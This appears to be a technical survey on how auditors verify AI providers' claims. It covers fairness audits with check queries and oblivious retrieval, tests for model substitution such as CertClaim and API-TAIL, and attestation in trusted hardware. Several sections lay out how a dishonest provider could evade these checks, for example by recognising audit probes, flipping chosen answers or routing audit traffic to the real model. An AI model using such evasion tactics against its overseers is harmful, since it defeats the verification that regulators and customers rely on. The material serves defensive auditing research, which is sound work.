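Suppose the insurer's true gap in approval rates is 0.12, the limit is 0.05, and the regulator sends 400 cases, 200 from each group. Changing one decision moves the measured gap by 0.005, so the insurer has to change 14 decisions to remove the excess 0.07. It could approve 14 people in the disadvantaged group whom it would normally refuse and answer the other 386 cases truthfully.

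Unbalanced audit sets make this easier. If only 40 of the 400 cases came from the smaller group, three flips could be enough. The regulator can't solve the problem just by asking more questions, because a larger audit set requires more flips but not a larger share of flipped answers. With the 40,000 cases in the insurer's contract, the number of flips rises to 1,400, which is still 3.5% of the answers. The contract's rule about confidence intervals would raise that number slightly.

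### Hidden check queries

The regulator can plant cases whose correct output she already knows. Godinot and colleagues call these canaries. If the provider flips one of them, she has caught it. Suppose there are k check queries among n audit cases, the provider flips m answers, and each check query has a chance q of going unrecognised. A given check query then exposes the provider with probability qm/n, and the chance that at least one does so is

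1 − (1 − qm/n)^k.

With 20 check queries, 14 flips in 400 answers and an insurer that recognises none of the check queries (q = 1), the chance of detection is 1 − 0.965²⁰, or about 51%. If the insurer recognises half of the check queries, the chance drops to 30%. The regulator needs 85 check queries for a 95% chance of detection at q = 1.

Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the known answers either by hiring people to label the cases or by submitting the cases to the provider's public service beforehand. Only the second works for the insurer. Its model agrees with the review panel about 96% of the time, so if the panel supplied the answers to 20 check queries, an honest insurer's model would disagree with at least one about 56% of the time. That false-alarm rate is higher than the 51% chance of catching a cheat.

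Decisions that the insurer has already sent to real customers make much better checks, because an honest insurer should reproduce nearly all of them. The change in chip arithmetic that Zhang and Chu tested flipped about one decision in 5,000. At that rate, fewer than 2% of audits with 85 check queries would raise a false alarm. For a language model that writes long answers and picks words partly at random, the auditor would need a looser definition of a match.

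### Hiding which answers the auditor reads

Check queries work better if the provider has to change more answers. That is the idea behind the *oblivious audit* that Godinot and colleagues propose. The provider answers a large pool of cases without learning which ones will count. The steps are:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set, C, that represents the population in the claim.
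2. The provider runs its model on every case in C and puts the answers in a table. It commits to the table by sending the auditor a digest.
3. The auditor draws the real audit set, S, at random from C and adds her check queries.
4. She reads the answers for S, and only those, through *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method for looking up an entry in a database without the database's owner learning which one.
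5. She verifies that the answers came from the table the provider committed to, compares the check queries with their known answers, and computes the gap.

Step 4 relies on an encryption scheme that lets the provider multiply and add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Suppose the table holds the answers 1, 0, 1, 1 and the auditor wants the third. She writes the list 0, 0, 1, 0, with a one in the position she wants, and encrypts each number. The provider multiplies each encrypted number by the matching answer and adds up the results. The total is an encrypted copy of the third answer, which only the auditor can decrypt. Because the provider performs the same operations on every entry, it can't tell which answer she wanted.

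The extra computation is modest. In the paper's measurements, one lookup in a 128 KiB table, which could hold about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond and 8 KiB of traffic. A lookup in an 8 GiB table took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB. With the smaller table, reading 40,000 answers would take under a minute and about 320 MiB of traffic, not counting the one-off preparation of the table. The provider also has to run its model on all of C instead of just S. The auditor receives no more answers than in an ordinary audit, which should make the method easier for a secretive provider to accept.

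### How much the hiding adds

If the insurer flips just enough answers to bring the gap in C to exactly 0.05, a random sample from C will come out above the limit about half the time. To pass reliably it has to overcorrect. The paper's main theorem puts a number on this. To pass with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to flip

⌈(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min⌉

answers in C, where N_min is the size of the smaller group in C and n_min its size in S. The square-root term is the safety margin.

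If the auditor draws the 20,000 cases per group in the insurer's contract from a candidate set of 100,000, split evenly between the groups, the insurer needs a safety margin of 0.021 and 4,547 flips for a 95% chance of passing. That is more than three times the 1,400 flips it needs when it knows the audit set. But the chance of detection depends on the share of answers flipped, which rises only from 3.5% to 4.5%, so with 20 check queries and q = 1, the chance of detection rises from 51% to 61%.

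Making the candidate set bigger doesn't help, because the number of flips and the number of answers both grow in proportion to it. The gain comes entirely from the safety margin, which shrinks as the audit set grows. The theorem gives a sufficient number of flips, but a provider may need fewer. For approval rates near 70%, an ordinary sampling calculation puts the margin the insurer needs at about 0.006 instead of 0.021, which would leave the chance of detection at about 54%.

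The paper's experiments look more favourable to the auditor. Godinot and colleagues trained models on data about credit-card defaults, criminal reoffending and hate speech, and considered a provider that wants to hide half of its model's unfairness. They calculated the auditor's chances by putting the numbers of flips into the detection formula, rather than by simulating audits. In the best case, race in the reoffending data, 50 check queries raised the chance of detection from 68% to 90%. For gender in the credit-card data, it rose from 20% to 36%. For the hate-speech data, in which the smaller group made up 8% of the candidates, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%, and a 50% chance of catching the provider would take about 1,200 check queries.

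The chance of detection often roughly doubled, but that seems to follow from the set-up. In all seven settings the theorem's safety margin was larger than the limit, so no amount of flipping could satisfy the theorem's condition. According to the paper, the count in such cases is the number of flips needed to erase the gap completely, and the reported numbers fit that in every setting. Erasing the whole gap instead of half of it requires flipping twice the share of answers.

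The oblivious audit is still useful where the provider would cooperate. It stops the provider from calculating its exact result in advance and fixes the answers before the auditor reads any of them, but most of the power to detect cheating comes from the check queries. The protocol also depends on the candidate set matching the population in the claim. If the regulator is persuaded by the insurer to leave out an awkward type of case, the audit won't detect how the insurer treats those customers.

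A stronger design would let the auditor send encrypted cases directly to the model, so the two sides would not have to agree on a candidate set. Godinot and colleagues consider this impractical for now, because running a whole neural network on encrypted inputs takes far more computation than looking up an answer, and checking that the provider ran the right model would add to that computation.

### Clever questions and secret knowledge

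Earlier theory suggests that choosing questions carefully won't help an auditor when the model is flexible. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies a provider that answers the audit truthfully and then switches models. The new model must give the same answers to the audited cases, in case the auditor asks again, but it can give any answer to other cases.

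If the provider's type of model can produce any pattern of answers at all, the range of gaps that remain possible after the audit has width

2 − (s₁ + s₀),

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of each group that the auditor queried. A gap can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, so a width of 2 means knowing nothing. Querying a tenth of each group reduces it only to 1.8. The formula contains nothing about *which* cases the auditor picked, so no strategy, however adaptive, beats random sampling.

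In the extreme version of this worst case, an insurer approves everybody in one group and nobody in the other except on the audited cases, and customers would notice. But the experiments support the same conclusion. The researchers tried 500 configurations of four types of model on three small datasets and audited 10% of each. On the two larger datasets, simple linear models left little room for a later switch. The room grew with a model's capacity, meaning its ability to fit arbitrary labels, and nearly reached the maximum on two of the three datasets. The researchers did not test language models, which have far greater capacity. A digest in the contract addresses this kind of cheating more directly than better questions would, provided something ties the digest to the running service.

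Knowing roughly what a good model would answer is more useful, but only if the auditor keeps that knowledge secret. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) considers an auditor who has her own labelled cases and flags the provider if its answers disagree with the labels too often. If the labels are public, the provider can look for answers that satisfy the fairness limit and stay close enough to the labels to avoid being flagged. Such answers must exist, because otherwise no provider with plausible answers could pass and an audit would be unnecessary.

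If the auditor keeps her labels secret, the provider has to guess which answers she will find plausible. Its best strategy is to change as few of its own answers as it can to appear fair, but the result sometimes falls outside what she considers plausible. This can happen only if her own labels are unfair. If they show no gap between the groups, making the provider's answers fairer also moves them closer to her labels, and in the paper's model the chance of detection is zero.

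In experiments with census employment data and celebrity photographs, providers could hide fairness gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. When the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 cases, providers could no longer hide any gap undetected in the task of recognising whether a person was smiling, but some unfairness stayed hidden in the other three settings. Smiling is easy to recognise, so good models all agree closely with the labels, and the auditor can treat even a small amount of disagreement as suspicious. Insurance cases that a review panel argues over are probably closer to the harder settings.

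### Comparing the audit with a second source

The proof that audit manipulation is undetectable assumes a single source of answers. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues therefore propose checking the audit interface against another source that the provider cannot easily tailor to the auditor, such as its public website. They cite discrepancies that researchers found between TikTok's official interface for researchers and its public one during the 2024 European elections.

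The two sources may not record the same things. An audit interface for a hiring tool might have a field for gender, while the public form accepts only a CV. The auditor can guess gender from first names, but some guesses will be wrong, so even an honest provider will produce some mismatches. She estimates the error rate beforehand and accuses the provider only if there are more mismatches than those errors would produce in 95% of honest cases.

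The researchers simulated this with census data and a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000. The model gave women favourable predictions at 0.24 times the rate for men, below the required 0.8. The simulated provider hid this by changing unfavourable answers for women to favourable ones on the audit interface. An auditor who relied on that interface alone would have passed the provider. When she used 127 of her 750 queries for cross-checks, guessing gender from names with 94.2% accuracy, she caught the provider in about 70% of cases.

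The method has two conditions. The auditor must estimate the error rate from independent data such as a census, because a provider that supplies the figure can exaggerate it until its own manipulation looks like noise. The provider must also not recognise the auditor on the public interface, so the paper suggests rotating internet addresses and imitating ordinary users. In the insurer's case, the regulator can more simply collect a random sample of the decision letters customers already have and put the same cases through the audit interface. The insurer sent those letters before anyone knew they would be evidence. Statistical tests of whether two interfaces run the same model follow a similar logic.

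### Terms that restrict testing

A regulator may have legal powers to demand answers, but a researcher or customer usually has to accept the provider's terms of service. Six of nine model companies have terms that can restrict benchmarking. Of the six, only Cohere explicitly mentions benchmarking, prohibiting use "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Abraham and Bucknall found that the other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have clauses against competing products that a company could plausibly stretch to cover benchmarking.

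Whether those five count as restrictions is debatable, since an auditor who publishes a safety test is not building a competing model. But a company can stop a test by closing the auditor's account, without winning that argument in court. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models under a clause of this kind, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. The two companies are direct competitors, so this is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic.

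Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for testing done in good faith for research, auditing or governance. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. The notice should come after the last query. If it came first, the provider could change how its model behaves during the test, and the safe harbour would protect only the tests that are easiest to manipulate. The protection should also cover disguised accounts, since auditors may need them to compare an audit interface with the public service.

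### Levels of access

Providers can also let auditors see much more than outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) for audits of companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the state of the art. Each successive level gives the auditor deeper access and relies less on the company's word. The cost figures are the paper's own rough estimates.

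| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can examine | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Outputs of several model versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training and test logs, incident records, staff in several departments | Hidden training runs, undisclosed systems, sophisticated fraud |
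| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, their weights and training data; any process or decision | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion between several parties, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of that, plus tests of the hardware and unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Completely new forms of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

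Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier companies and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They judged that auditors could already carry out AAL-1 audits and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

The recommended baseline, AAL-1, is not enough for auditing a dishonest provider, because auditors take the provider's statements largely at face value. AAL-2 is better at catching some kinds of cheating. Auditors check that the audited model is the deployed one, and they repeat a sample of the provider's own tests, which can expose a provider that ran twenty tests and published only the best one. But they still assume that the provider is not actively deceiving them. Only AAL-3 and AAL-4 are designed to catch deliberate deception.

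The levels describe audits of whole companies, including security, governance and models that only staff use. Brundage and colleagues want this breadth because an auditor can assess a flagship product correctly and still miss a riskier system elsewhere in the company. A regulator with one question about one insurer's model needs a much narrower audit. If she could run that model on her own secure computer, the insurer would never see her cases and could not change any answers. She would then only have to confirm that her copy is the model that customers use.

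### Why providers limit access, and on what terms they might grant it

Giving auditors weights and internal documents is risky for a provider. As with escrow, every extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves, who could run the model without the provider's safety filters. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier companies have had AI-related intellectual property stolen. Privacy law can limit who may see training data, and export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing some technical information. An auditor who works for several competitors might pass secrets from one to another.

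These are good reasons to control access, but they don't justify refusing it. Companies already open confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers. In a merger, a "clean team" can examine sensitive data in an isolated room or computer system while staying out of the business decisions that the data could influence. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests similar arrangements for models. Auditors could work on the company's premises, use monitored laptops, split the audit so that no one person sees everything, and sign contracts that make them liable for leaks.

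Protecting the provider's weights while letting it watch the auditor's test cases would bring back the original problem, so the paper calls for test environments that also keep the provider from observing or influencing the tests. The non-profit OpenMined has tried software for evaluations that protect both sides with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, using secure enclaves on NVIDIA chips, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

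A company can still refuse. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors do, with a fair process for settling disagreements. The insurer's contract could include the same rule. If the insurer will not let the regulator test its model without the insurer watching, the claim that its gap is at most 0.05 would count as unverified.

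## Testing by query whether the served model is the claimed one

An auditor who has tested a copy of a model still has to find out whether customers are using the same model. If the provider offers no proof, she can send queries to the public service and try to tell from the answers which model produced them. Customers can do this too, because it takes little more than an ordinary account.

### Who substitutes models, and how often

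A provider can charge for a large model, answer with a small one, and keep the difference in computing costs. Users can't detect the substitution from any single answer. Most of the evidence of such substitution concerns resellers. *Gateways* sell access to many developers' models through one interface. *Shadow APIs* sell access in countries that the developers don't serve, without documenting where their answers come from.

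*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced 17 shadow APIs through the code of 187 research papers, then tested eight models on each of three of the APIs. A fingerprinting program matched 11 of these 24 model offerings to a model other than the one advertised. Two of the shadow APIs sold a "GPT-5" whose answers most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of the two charged OpenAI's full price.

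Probably not all 11 mismatches are frauds. In two of them, the program identified a larger model than the customer had ordered (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini), which would cost the reseller more. The two suspicious GPT-5 services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics contest, and a model as small as GLM-4-9B could hardly score that high. Either the program identified the wrong substitute or the resellers sent harder questions to a better model.

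Gateways show a similar spread. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, trained classifiers on the official services' answers to 55 questions, then asked ten commercial gateways each question five times per model. The classifier recognised 97% of the official GPT-5's answers as GPT-5's. Among the nine gateways that sold GPT-5, that share ranged from 13% to 97% and was below half at three. One gateway also charged 63% more for GPT-4o than its own prices and usage figures implied.

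The classifiers were trained to recognize each model under one fixed group of settings, so a hidden system prompt could also lower these shares. A share of 13% is strong evidence that something differs from the official service, but weaker evidence of what the difference is. Both studies used answers from the developers' own services as the honest baseline and did not audit those services.

### Substitution as a hypothesis test

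Let P(y|x) be the probability that the claimed model gives answer y to prompt x, and Q(y|x) the same probability for the service under suspicion. In the formulation that Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, use, the *null hypothesis* is that the provider is honest:

H₀: Q(y|x) = P(y|x) for the prompts that users send.

The auditor collects answers and computes a *p-value*, the probability of seeing evidence at least this suspicious if H₀ is true. She rejects the provider's claim if the p-value is at or below a level α, usually 5%. The test can wrongly reject an honest provider's claim or miss a substituted model. Its *power* is the probability that it detects a substitute.

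When most services are honest, a large share of a test's accusations can be false even if α is small. On services whose true models the researchers knew, the fingerprinting program from the shadow-API study wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. If an auditor ran it on 1,000 services, 50 of which were cheating, it would flag about 48 of the cheating services and about 29 honest ones, so roughly three in eight accusations would be false.

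The auditor also needs samples that she knows came from the claimed model. If the model is open, she can download the weights and generate the samples herself. If it is closed, she usually has to get them from the developer's service. That works for auditing a gateway, but if she is auditing the developer, she has no independent samples for comparison. The insurer's model is private, so the regulator would need a trusted copy, such as one held in escrow.

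### What the tests compare

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two piles of text, one from the claimed model and one from the service. The similarity of two texts is the number of positions at which they have the same token (a word or piece of a word). With S as the average similarity between texts from the named piles, the test computes

MMD² = S(reference, reference) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(reference, service).

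If one model wrote both piles, texts from different piles are as alike as texts from the same pile, and the result is close to zero. To decide how far from zero is suspicious, the auditor shuffles the texts between the piles, perhaps a thousand times, and recomputes the result each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the one from the original piles.

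This test needs several answers to each prompt, a pattern that a provider could notice. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one. The auditor generates 100 answers to the same prompt with her own copy of the model, adds the service's answer, and ranks all 101 by the probability her copy assigns to them. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to land in any of the 101 places. Over 100 prompts, about ten of the service's answers should land in the lowest tenth. If 40 do, a different model probably produced them. The method works only for open models, and Zhu and colleagues did not test it against a provider who knows about it.

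Some services return the probability the model gave each token. An auditor with her own copy of the claimed model can compute the same probabilities and compare them. Cai and colleagues judged this the strongest of the software methods because the probabilities are sensitive even to small changes in the weights. But the probabilities also vary a little between chips and software packages, and a provider can stop returning them. Four of the 11 providers in the study's March 2025 survey did not offer them.

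*Fingerprint queries* are questions that different models tend to answer differently. The naive version is "Who are you?", which a provider can defeat with a system prompt that tells the model what to reply. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a method that uses requests for random digits or coin flips. Models are poor at producing randomness, and their biases differ from model to model.

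IRIS can also estimate what share of requests goes to a substitute. Suppose the real model gives an odd-looking reply 2% of the time and the substitute gives one 62% of the time. If 20% of the service's replies look odd, the estimated share is (0.20 − 0.02) / (0.62 − 0.02), or 30%. In tests on pairs of commercial models that were distinguishable enough to qualify, IRIS detected 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms. The auditor uses a pilot run on known models to set the number of queries before she contacts the suspect service, so she can't keep querying until she gets the verdict she wants.

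When Zhang, Zhang and Qin used IRIS to compare providers that sold the same model, it flagged 14 of 15 pairs as different. They attribute this to real differences in number formats and low-level code. The outputs did differ, but that is not enough to show that any provider was cheating.

### What defeated the early tests

The Berkeley study by Cai and colleagues, an early systematic comparison of these methods against a provider trying to evade them, found that three of the provider's tactics worked well.

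*Quantization*, which stores the same model's weights in a lower-precision number format, was hard to detect. Earlier work had found that classifiers could tell different models' writing apart about 98% of the time. But when classifiers were used to tell four models from their own 8-bit versions, they scored between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. Benchmarks did little better. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

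Comparing text distributions failed to detect partial routing, in which the provider sends only some requests to the substitute. When a fifth of the answers came from a quantized version, the test rejected the claim about 5% of the time, as often as it would reject an honest provider's. For the smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the substitute.

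The remaining tactic, benchmark evasion, is to answer well-known test questions with the real model and everything else with the cheap one. Cai and colleagues reasoned about this tactic but did not test it in an experiment.

Honest services can also look dishonest. With random word choice turned off, the same model should in principle give the same answer everywhere. But when researchers sent 100 prompts to several commercial services, the outputs never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models.

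Newer tests use more natural prompts and are much better at detecting quantization and partial routing. Researchers had to change the null hypothesis before they could use these tests fairly.

### Allowing for honest changes of configuration

H₀ above assumes the claimed model has a single pattern of answers, but honest changes to the prompt or the reasoning setting also alter its answers. *CertClaim* (November 2026) measured how much this matters for coding agents, AI services that read, edit and run a customer's code.

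The researchers listed nine legitimate ways to serve Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba. These included turning reasoning on or off, adding either of two system prompts, using either of two 8-bit versions, and adding a stored note about the customer's project. Each of six existing tests wrongly flagged honest providers in at least one of the nine cases. Three of the tests, IRIS and the distribution and ranking tests described above, flagged the honest provider in every audit where it had switched reasoning off.

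CertClaim's own evidence did no better when compared with the default configuration alone, which led to false accusations in 68.6% of honest audits. Allowing all nine configurations reduced that rate to 1.4%. For the other seven models in the study, the false accusation rate ranged from 5.6% to 86.8% with the default configuration alone and from 0% to 7.1% with all nine.

More queries make the first error, falsely accusing an honest provider, more common. An honest service in a different configuration produces a different distribution of answers, so H₀ is false for it, and a good test will detect any real difference given enough queries. Suppose switching off reasoning shifts some score by a fifth of its standard deviation. A test at the 5% level then rejects H₀ for the honest provider about 17% of the time with 25 observations and about 98% of the time with 400. In CertClaim's experiments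 on open models, quadrupling the audit size raised the average false accusation rate from 23.7% to 37.0%.

Tolerating small differences from the default does not reliably separate authorised configurations from substitutes, because three of the authorised configurations changed the agent's behaviour more than three altered versions of the model did. Even a tolerance chosen with hindsight, just wide enough to accept every authorised configuration, detected none of those three versions and only 26.3% of substitutes overall.

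CertClaim instead compares the service with every configuration that the claim authorises, a list the paper calls the *deployment contract*:

1. The auditor runs coding tasks on the claimed model in every permitted configuration and records how it behaves.
2. She gives similar tasks to the service. In the main set, each comes in two versions that differ in one respect, such as whether a test run fails temporarily. She records the agent's sequence of actions, the number of calls it makes and the length of its output, and sends separate probes such as the ranking test.
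3. For each configuration g, she combines the evidence into one p-value: p_g = min{1, (1 + E) × min(p_in, p₁, …, p_E)}. Here p_in summarises behaviour during the tasks and p₁ to p_E come from the E separate probes. The factor 1 + E corrects for giving the evidence several chances to look suspicious.
4. She rejects the claim only if p_g is at or below α for every configuration.

An honest provider is using one of the listed configurations, and that configuration's p-value is α or below with probability at most α. The auditor rejects the claim only if every p-value is that low, so the chance of a false accusation is at most α no matter how many queries the auditor sends. This assumes that the reference runs are representative of the honest service.

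The evidence also has to fit a *single* configuration. Take a made-up case with one separate probe:

| Configuration | p-value from behaviour | p-value from probe | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Reasoning off | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.004 |

The behaviour fits the first configuration, but the probe result fits the second. CertClaim rejects the claim at α = 0.05 because neither configuration fits both kinds of evidence. A looser rule that matched each kind of evidence to a configuration separately would accept it. When a provider served a 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-27B in an authorised configuration, the looser rule detected it in 66.7% of audits and CertClaim detected it in all of them.

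The experiments covered claims about eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and used 44 models in all. Across 18 combinations of claim, agent software and task set, CertClaim's average AUC was 0.992. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen substitute is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest service, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. No existing method averaged above 0.77.

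CertClaim also met the study's standard for false accusations in all 18 combinations, while the best existing method met it in 12. That standard allows for sampling error, so a measured rate of 7.1% passed despite the 5% target. The results for the five closed models also warrant caution because their reference answers came through a commercial gateway, and according to the paper, the gateway's labels do not establish exactly which version answered.

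### Providers that adapt to the test

The researchers also tested CertClaim against tactics that a provider who knows the method might use. When the provider served the substitute in whichever authorised configuration made it look most like the real model, CertClaim still caught 90% to 100% of these services, depending on the claimed model. When the provider sent half of its traffic to a substitute, CertClaim caught it in 88% to 100% of audits with one batch of tasks and in every audit with four. When the provider sent a quarter of its traffic to a substitute, CertClaim caught it in 87% to 100% of audits with four batches.

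A provider could evade detection more effectively by recognising the audit. The separate probes look different from ordinary coding requests, so the provider could answer them with the claimed model. If it did so for half of the ranking probes, detection of the 4-bit version fell to 15%. A simple text classifier that had seen ten leaked audits could pick out at least 99.6% of audits built from artificial coding tasks, but at most 1.1% when the auditor used real bug reports from the same software projects as other customers. Using real bug reports is therefore a practical defence for coding services, although the researchers tested it for only one claimed model.

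CertClaim often missed substitutes that were very similar to the real model, such as Devstral, an open coding model from Mistral, blended with small amounts of its predecessor. No test could do much better if a substitute's answers are almost indistinguishable from those of the real model in some permitted configuration. Permitting more configurations in the contract can only make this problem worse.

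### Catching substitution in one request out of ten

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) focuses on providers that only occasionally substitute another model. It observes that an honest change of settings shifts all the answers together, while occasional substitution adds a few answers that don't fit, and it builds a three-step method on that difference.

1. The auditor runs each returned answer through her own copy of the claimed model and computes z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²), adding up over the tokens. Here sₜ is how surprising the model finds token t (minus the logarithm of its probability), Hₜ is the surprise it expects at that point, and σₜ² is the variance. A large z means the claimed model would be unlikely to write that answer.
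2. She finds the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random word choice is, at which the z scores add up to roughly zero. This absorbs shifts that affect the whole batch.
3. She counts the answers with z above 3 and flags the service if there are more than an honest one should produce. To set the limit, she simulates honest audits in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, finds the count that 95% of audits stay within for each, and uses the largest.

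With 200 requests, the limit was between 5 and 8 odd answers. A provider that substitutes another model on a tenth of requests returns about 20 answers from that model, so fewer than half of them need to be odd to exceed the limit. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor.

On 26 services that the researchers classed as honest from their documentation and a short check, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. At 10% substitution, power was at least 0.69 in 13 of 16 settings. These were simulated audits, which mixed real answers from the substitute with answers that the researchers generated from the claimed model. The results for Qwen3.8-27B show where the method struggles:

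| Substitute on 10% of 200 requests | Power, short answers | Power, long answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model in the same family | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model with a different design | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's own platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |

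More data did not help in the last case, where the substitute was an older release of the same size. Even with 400 requests and a quarter of the traffic substituted, the test's power on long answers was only 0.07. Such a substitution may save a provider little money, so this weakness matters less for detecting fraud than for detecting an unannounced return to an old version.

Under the same allowance for honest configurations, adapted versions of the distribution and ranking tests had no power to detect the main 10% substitutions in the short-answer trials. But API-TAIL also depends on a good list of honest configurations. When the researchers left settings that discourage a model from repeating itself off the list, false alarms for the Qwen developer's own service rose from 3.5% to 26.9%. A service that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with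 long ones. A failed audit therefore doesn't prove that a provider substituted a model, since a disclosed system prompt can also cause one.

### What passing establishes

A service can run the right model and still give much worse answers. At all three shadow APIs in *Real Money, Fake Models*, the fingerprinting program correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the model's accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, against 84% on Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning. To rule this out, a contract would have to restrict the reasoning settings as well as name the model.

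If the claimed model is unsafe or unfair, a faithful copy of it will be too. The insurer's regulator could use an identity test to check that her fairness measurement applies to the model being served, but she would still have to make the measurement.

Identity tests, like other audits by query, can fail if the provider recognises the auditor and treats her differently from customers. Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no software test was reliable against a determined adversary, and recommended hardware attestation instead. CertClaim and API-TAIL have made substitution much harder to hide, but Cai and colleagues' conclusion still seems to hold, because a provider that recognises the probes can conceal some substitutes.

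## Running the test inside trusted hardware

Running the test in an enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is meant to stop the provider from seeing the test cases or altering the answers, even if the provider owns the computer. Recent server chips from Intel and AMD can run an entire virtual machine in an enclave and encrypt its memory with keys that the rest of the computer never receives.

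### How remote attestation works

The insurance regulator can't look inside the insurer's computer, so she needs evidence that the agreed test program is running in a genuine enclave. *Remote attestation* provides it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe the procedure for Intel's TDX technology. Applied to the insurer, it goes roughly like this:

1. The insurer's computer loads a software image that contains the test program and asks the processor to start an enclave from it.
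2. The processor hashes the image before the enclave starts. This hash is the *launch digest*. The insurer is free to load a doctored image, but the digest will then be different.
3. The regulator sends a random number, called a challenge. When the test finishes, the program writes the challenge into a field for its own data, next to digests of the model, the test cases and the result.
4. The processor combines the launch digest and the data field in a report, and adds a code that only the processor can compute. A separate Intel enclave checks the code and signs the report.
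5. The regulator checks the signature. The signing key has a certificate, another certificate vouches for that one, and the chain ends at a certificate from Intel. This tells her that the key belongs to a genuine Intel processor.
6. She looks for her challenge in the report. Without it, the insurer could send her an old report about a model it no longer uses.
7. She compares the launch digest with the one she expects. If the source code and build steps are public, she can build the image herself and compute the digest. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's equivalent technology, lists a public tool that does the computation.

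The test result can't be trusted unless the launch digest is compared with that of a published build, a step that is easy to neglect. An enclave running a program that prints "96%" for any model would still produce a genuine signature, a valid certificate chain and the right challenge. Only the launch digest would reveal this, and only if someone had read the published build's source code.

Large models also need a graphics processor (GPU), which needs its own attestation. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs sign a report on their firmware and settings and exchange data with the enclave over an encrypted link. If the insurer attached an ordinary GPU, this report would be missing. The launch digest doesn't cover the weights either, so the program in the enclave has to hash them as it reads them or check them against a Merkle root, as Tinfoil does.

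### Auditing a secret model with secret questions

Schnabl and colleagues designed Attestable Audits, a three-stage protocol, for cases where the provider won't reveal its model's weights and the auditor won't reveal her test.

The first step, which is optional, makes a smaller copy of the model. An enclave starts, generates a pair of encryption keys and attests to the public key. The insurer checks the attestation to confirm that only this enclave can decrypt the upload, then sends its encrypted weights. The enclave compresses the weights to a lower-precision format, hashes both versions, signs a statement linking the two hashes, and returns the smaller model encrypted.

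The audit takes place in a fresh enclave. The insurer uploads the model and the regulator uploads her test code and cases, all encrypted. The enclave's program runs the test, publishes a single overall result with an attestation, and shuts the enclave down. This keeps the cases hidden from the insurer and the weights hidden from the regulator.

In the serving stage, another enclave downloads the earlier attestations from a public log and loads the insurer's model. If the model's digest doesn't match that of the audited model, the enclave shuts down. Otherwise it answers customers and attaches a signed statement to each answer, linking the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. A customer who receives a bad answer can use the statement to show the regulator that the audited model produced it.

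| Stage | What the signed statement links | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing | The full model and its smaller copy | Is the deployed model the claimed one? (in part) |
| Auditing | The model, the test code, the cases and the result | Did the test run correctly? |
| Serving | The loaded model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result | Is the deployed model the claimed one? |

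Whether the result holds for real users depends on which cases the regulator uploads. No stage checks that these cases are representative, so the enclave would sign a score on unrepresentative ones too.

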